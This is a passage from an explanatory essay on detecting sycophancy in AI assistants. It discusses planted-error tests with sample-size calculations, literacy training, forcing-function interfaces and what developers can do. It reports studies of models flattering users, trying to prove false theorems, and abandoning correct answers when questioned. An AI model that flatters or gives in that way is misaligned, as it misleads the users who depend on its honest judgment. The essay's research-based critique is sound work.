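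A person who knows the trade may recall that the bakery is closed without being told. But people are not a perfect standard either. In the disputes that Isley and colleagues used, the top Reddit comment and the sampled model both blamed the person asking, and participants disagreed with that verdict 27% of the time. Friends can also flatter, and they won't review as many versions of the plan as software can.

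### Planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that the user puts into a request to see whether the assistant objects. Unlike the other checks, it directly measures the chance that the assistant will challenge a wrong claim. The café owner might ask for help with a staffing plan that counts one employee twice, then record whether the reply points this out. She should also include some correct but surprising claims, because an assistant that objects to everything would otherwise get full marks. She should keep memory off, or the assistant may store the false information and use it later.

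*It agrees because you pushed back* describes a large test of this kind, BrokenMath, which asked ten models in 2025 to prove false mathematical statements. GPT-5 did best, but still tried to prove 29% of the statements. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but the method still works.

Suppose the assistant catches 80% of planted errors at first and 50% after an update. By the usual standard (a 5% two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the change), the number of errors she must plant in each period is:

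(1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.50))² ÷ (0.80 − 0.50)² ≈ 39

The 0.65 is the average of the two rates. Detecting the same decline from ordinary objections would take about 490 claims in each period, because most of those claims would be correct. Other declines need more or fewer planted errors:

| Share of planted errors caught falls from 80% to | Errors needed in each period |
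|---|---|
| 70% | about 290 |
| 60% | about 80 |
| 50% | about 39 |
| 20% | about 10 |

If she plants ten errors a month, she needs four months of results from before the update and four from after it. If she compared just one month with the next, the test would detect a drop in the expected number of caught errors from eight to five only about a quarter of the time. In 11% of such comparisons, the second month's count would be no lower than the first's. If nothing had changed, she would still see a drop of three or more in about 8% of comparisons, or roughly once a year.

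With ten errors a month, however, she would have about an 80% chance of detecting a collapse within a month if the assistant went from catching 80% of errors to 20%. If long testing had already established the old rate precisely, she would need only about 17 errors after the update to detect a fall to 50%. These figures assume the errors are all different, and she would learn less from ten versions of the same one.

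The bigger problem is that people plant errors they can see, not the kind they miss. Suppose the assistant catches 95% of obvious errors, such as a wrong sum, but only 40% of subtle ones, such as treating a temporary rise in takings as permanent. If the café owner plants only wrong sums, she will think it catches nearly everything. If an update then cuts its catch rate for subtle errors to 20%, her test score will stay at 95%. She could get a more realistic result by reusing real mistakes of hers that her accountant caught, with the names and numbers changed.

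### Asking the assistant about itself

Asking the assistant whether it is just agreeing with her would be much quicker but is unlikely to help, because there is little reason to expect a sycophantic assistant to answer differently from a rigorous one. Believing a denial would repeat Roxanne's mistake with the petrol gauge, since a sycophantic assistant might deny it to reassure her. It might also admit it because she seems to suspect it.

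A model's confession is weak evidence too. *Not One Belief* describes an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which the question "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. The models were often just giving in when they retracted an answer. The experiment tested answers, not the models' descriptions of themselves, but a model that drops a correct answer when the user sounds doubtful may well drop a correct self-description for the same reason.

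Telling an assistant not to be sycophantic, as opposed to asking whether it is, helped somewhat in the study by Dubois and colleagues. Asking for the strongest reason not to sign the lease is better still, because the café owner can check the reason. But an assistant can come up with an objection to any plan, so she has to judge the objection on its merits.

### Lessons about AI

All of these checks require effort from the user, so researchers have also tried teaching people to be more careful. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction.

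| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a correct suggestion | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in accepting wrong suggestions was not significant, but the rise in rejecting correct ones was (p = 0.025). There were so few students that the lesson could have cut over-reliance by as much as 27 points or increased it by as much as 13. Some students may have rejected correct suggestions because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance, so their result mainly shows that a few minutes' reading does not reliably help.

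Longer lessons may work better. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* describes a study of 116 younger pupils, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop on AI's faults, including sycophancy. Those who attended asked follow-up questions more often than the rest (59% against 28%) and judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct. Pupils' confidence about AI did not predict how well they used it.

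Urging people to be sceptical seems less promising, like warning labels. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that got worse during the experiment, much as an assistant might get worse without its user being told. According to TRR 318's *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, encouraging distrust did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

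One reason may be that different people need opposite advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial that showed people how well they had judged their own performance. Afterwards, those who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately. Across all 87 people who had misjudged themselves, the effect on behaviour was not significant.

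### Practising with failures

People may learn more from seeing a tool fail than from reading that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers used results from 23 students, all of whom they had warned that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid also missed two faults out of ten during training.

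In the main session, the aid worked perfectly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups missed it at similar rates (22% and 18%), so the first group had apparently learned the same lesson from a single failure.

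When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students followed it, whether or not they had seen missed alarms in training. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch any more closely for missed alarms.

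This qualifies the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias. Practice can help, but mainly against the kind of failure people have practised with. Lessons about AI usually show invented facts and bad reasoning, which resemble wrong diagnoses, whereas a missing objection is more like a missed alarm. To prepare people for it, a lesson would have to show them a helpful, accurate reply and then reveal what it had left out. This still needs testing, because the groups were tiny and the task was very different from conversation.

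### Interfaces that make people think first

Designers can build a check into the tool so that users don't have to remember to do it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they accept advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

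| | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to pause or decide first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The interruptions reduced over-reliance, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people seem to have also followed fewer correct suggestions, which offset most of the gain. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first, the design closest to the café owner's written answer, was not clearly better than a delay.

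People found the interruptions more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that, on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, interrupting people who enjoy effortful thinking helped them more than it helped others. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

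Later designs ask people to think about something specific. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which users were better at recognising flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to plans for writing tasks, and the researchers planted errors in some of the plans. In one version, users must name an assumption behind at least one step before they can continue. In another, they pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. The first prompt suits the café owner well because her plan assumes that the rise in takings will last.

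Designs that force people to think can also backfire. *Who Does What?* cites work in which they made automation bias worse, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

### What checking costs

Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes 78 planted errors, or about four hours at three minutes each. That is a long time to spend finding out whether an assistant has changed, especially if another update arrives before the user finishes. Asking about the lease from both sides takes perhaps ten minutes and can turn up the objection she needs. For a single important decision, looking for the missing objection is therefore a better use of time than measuring the assistant.

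Checks also lead users to reject good advice, as the Estonian students did. How much this matters depends on how often the assistant is right. If 95 suggestions in 100 are correct, a user who becomes 10 percentage points more likely to reject any suggestion will, on average, turn down at least 19 good ones for every bad one she avoids. General suspicion of such an accurate assistant is therefore worthwhile only if one bad suggestion does more harm than 19 good ones do good.

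People also stop checking, because most checks find nothing. They are more likely to check when it is easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which over-reliance fell to zero when the explanation made the AI's mistake obvious. An assistant can't highlight an objection it has left out, but it could list the arguments for and against every major decision, so that users could at least see when one list was short.

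### Whether developers should do this instead

There is a strong case that users shouldn't have to run these checks themselves. Those who most need to be challenged may also be the least likely to seek it out. A developer can test a model on thousands of planted errors overnight, knows when it changed the model, and can fix the problems it finds for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of *Ask Don't Tell* also recommends that developers instruct their models to reword a user's statement as a question before answering, which would spare users from learning to do it themselves.

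Developers' goodwill may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues argue that because people prefer and trust sycophantic replies, developers have an incentive to train models to produce them, and that someone must deal with this incentive explicitly. Parikh found that recent models resist one way of fishing for agreement but give in to another, so developers may have fixed only the version of the problem they tested for. Outsiders with no stake in the result could catch this by changing the tests regularly.

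In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) attribute over-reliance to the model, the system's design and the user together. On that view, developers can take over much of the work of preventing it, but they can't know how much a lease matters to a particular person or what she has left out of her account.

Users want different amounts of challenge, which is the main objection to leaving it all to developers. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort, and someone who has already weighed the bakery's reopening doesn't need to hear about it again. Dubois and colleagues accept that reducing sycophancy too aggressively could make assistants seem cold, and suggest exceptions where people explicitly want reassurance.

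Much of this disagreement is about tone, which developers can change separately from the verdict. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its leniency score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it began to favour the person asking. When they had it reach a judgement first and then soften the wording, the score was 0.48. Participants preferred the gentler wording even when they thought the person asking was in the wrong. A user who types "be kinder to me" into her settings may therefore make the assistant less independent without realising it. A developer could instead offer her a kinder assistant that reaches the same verdicts.

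That doesn't settle how many objections an assistant should raise, and people can reasonably disagree about the number. A setting would let users choose, and a user who chose fewer objections would at least know why she was getting fewer. But she might choose it while asking for recipes and forget about it by the time she plans the lease, so the assistant would still need to raise the most serious objections whatever the setting.
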